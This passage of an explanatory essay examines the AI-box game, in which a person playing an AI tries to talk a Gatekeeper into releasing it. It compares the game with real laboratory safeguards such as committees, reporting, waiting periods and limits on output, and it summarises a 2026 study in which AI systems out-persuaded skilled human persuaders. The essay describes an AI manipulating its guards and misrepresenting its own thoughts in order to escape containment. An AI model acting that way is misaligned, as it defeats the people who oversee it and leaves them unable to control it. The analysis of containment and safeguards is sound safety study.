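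The game also counts only a voluntary release as an escape. *I played as AI in AI Box, and it was generally frustrating* describes the AI player's loss after 2 hours and 20 minutes against a Gatekeeper who behaved like a bureaucracy. The Gatekeeper kept replying that a test was illegal, or went away to check with someone and came back with another question. The Gatekeeper never let the AI out, but did agree to give it access to the medical databases of 500 American hospitals and round-the-clock video from people's phones, and to release nanobots into the atmosphere. A real AI with all that would hardly be confined, but by Yudkowsky's rules the Gatekeeper won.

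### How the game overstates the threat

In other ways the Gatekeeper is much easier to beat than a laboratory would be, because he works alone and has full authority to release the AI. Yudkowsky's list of variants includes a harder case, in which any member of a committee can physically free the AI but is allowed to only if the others agree. The AI may speak to each member in secret, and the member may tell the others what it said.

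The risk of being reported could greatly reduce an AI's chance of getting out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI approaches five such guards in turn and each has a 10 per cent chance of giving in. If nobody ever reports it, the AI has a 41 per cent chance of getting out. If each guard instead has a 50 per cent chance of reporting the approach, and any report ends the attempt, the AI's chance falls to about 16 per cent. An organisation might therefore gain a lot from requiring guards to tell each other what the AI said.

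The rule that the Gatekeeper must keep listening also favours the AI party. One critic counted this among the game's biggest flaws, because the AI party can be so unpleasant that the Gatekeeper gives in to end the conversation. A real guard could leave the room. Someone would eventually have to read what the AI wrote, but could do so the next morning and with colleagues.

A Gatekeeper must also accept the AI party's report of every test. Yudkowsky's reason is that the imaginary AI is advanced enough to rewrite its own code and "manipulate the appearance of its own thoughts". This may be sensible for inspections of the AI itself, but it is much less convincing for a cancer drug, which doctors could test on patients without relying on the AI's report.

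The same goes for time to think. In the game, a Gatekeeper who asks for a week is just told that the week has passed. But after Tuxedage defeated him, SoundLogic said he no longer stood by his decision and described having gone through a "let the AI out of the box phase". A laboratory that made its guards wait a week before acting might have prevented his mistake, but the game's rules make this impossible to test.

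Finally, a laboratory could train its guards by giving them practice games and letting them read earlier conversations, as one forum member suggested. Yudkowsky's secrecy rule prevented his Gatekeepers from preparing this way.

### Releasing nothing

Another complaint is that the Gatekeeper has nothing dangerous to guard. One reader said Datawitch "obviously knew" they were not letting a dangerous superintelligence loose, and asked how typing the words in a game could show what Datawitch would do if they believed the danger was real.

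Datawitch replied that the stakes are lower in the game but the Gatekeeper's job is also much easier, since he faces an ordinary person for a couple of hours. They thought a human's ability to win under such handicaps was only weak evidence that a superintelligence could, and didn't claim that the two differences cancel out. This seems about right. The lower stakes do limit what a win can show, because people often do things in a game that they would never do at work. But they don't explain why Gatekeepers who expected to refuse, and knew all along that it was a game, gave in.

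Carl Shulman, who released the AI in one of Yudkowsky's games, called the game "a bit of evidence" but continued to support boxes and other limits on an AI's abilities. He thought such limits would work best on systems only modestly more intelligent than humans. They also seemed cheap to him, and he thought they might help with more powerful systems too. His position is consistent, because a safeguard that can fail is still worth having if there are others behind it.

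Another reader of Datawitch's account saw a more immediate use for the result at AI companies. Before a company connects a new model to the internet, employees read some of its output and decide whether the model is safe to release. The reader suspected that many of these employees would say they could not be talked into a bad decision. The games are relevant to that confidence, even though these employees are not guarding a sealed AI alone.

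### Later players

Other people have reported both wins and losses, sometimes under revised rules such as Tuxedage's. Tuxedage reported that, playing as the AI, he lost once in January 2013, then beat SoundLogic, then lost twice more that September. Datawitch released an AI played by a housemate, Ra, in a game with no money at stake and no public announcement beforehand. The discussion of their account dates from January 2024 or later, because one reply links to a news story from that month. These reports can't give a success rate, because players choose which games to write about. One reader, who had won as the Gatekeeper, wondered whether people fail to report the wins they expected.

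### Persuasion by real AI systems

Researchers no longer need a person to play the AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The researchers came mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute.

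Three of the experiments were about political opinions. Each participant rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a proposal, such as raising Britain's state pension age. They then had a text conversation with an AI or a human who argued for the proposal, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was human, and they measured each persuader's effect against a control group that chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

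| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions, and they had about eight hours of paid research before the first experiment. During coaching, they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. The AI was still more persuasive. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the different groups of humans.

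In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by about 6 pence, and the AI increased it by about 17 pence.

The AI's lead seems to have come mostly from how much it could write. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable factual claims in its conversations also fell, from about 37 to about 12. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites earlier experiments that also found factual detail to be the main source of AI persuasion. The studies it reviews have mixed results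 on whether tailoring a message to the individual helps much.

This suggests that a laboratory could make its AI safer by limiting how much it writes and how quickly. The AI-box game can't test this precaution, because the person playing the AI already types slowly. The limit would reduce the danger but not remove it, since the slower AI still changed people's opinions about as much as the best humans did.

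The study is far better evidence than five private games, although its authors also withheld most of the conversations. They published only 24 examples, partly because people could use transcripts labelled with their outcomes to train more persuasive AI. But they registered their plans in advance, assigned participants to persuaders at random, and released the data behind the results, so readers can check the comparison without seeing every conversation.

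However, the study measured changes of opinion, which are very different from a decision to release an AI. A participant who moved from 40 to 53 on the pension age had broken no promise and put nobody in danger. A guard would know that he was talking to an AI, would have resolved beforehand to refuse, and would have to disobey his employer to release it. He would also have few independent facts, since much of the evidence about the AI's intentions would come from the AI.

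The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, several months after most of the conversations, they found that much of the change in opinion had gone, and they could no longer detect any effect on donations. Fading would protect a laboratory that made its guards wait before acting, but not one that let them open the box at the end of the conversation.
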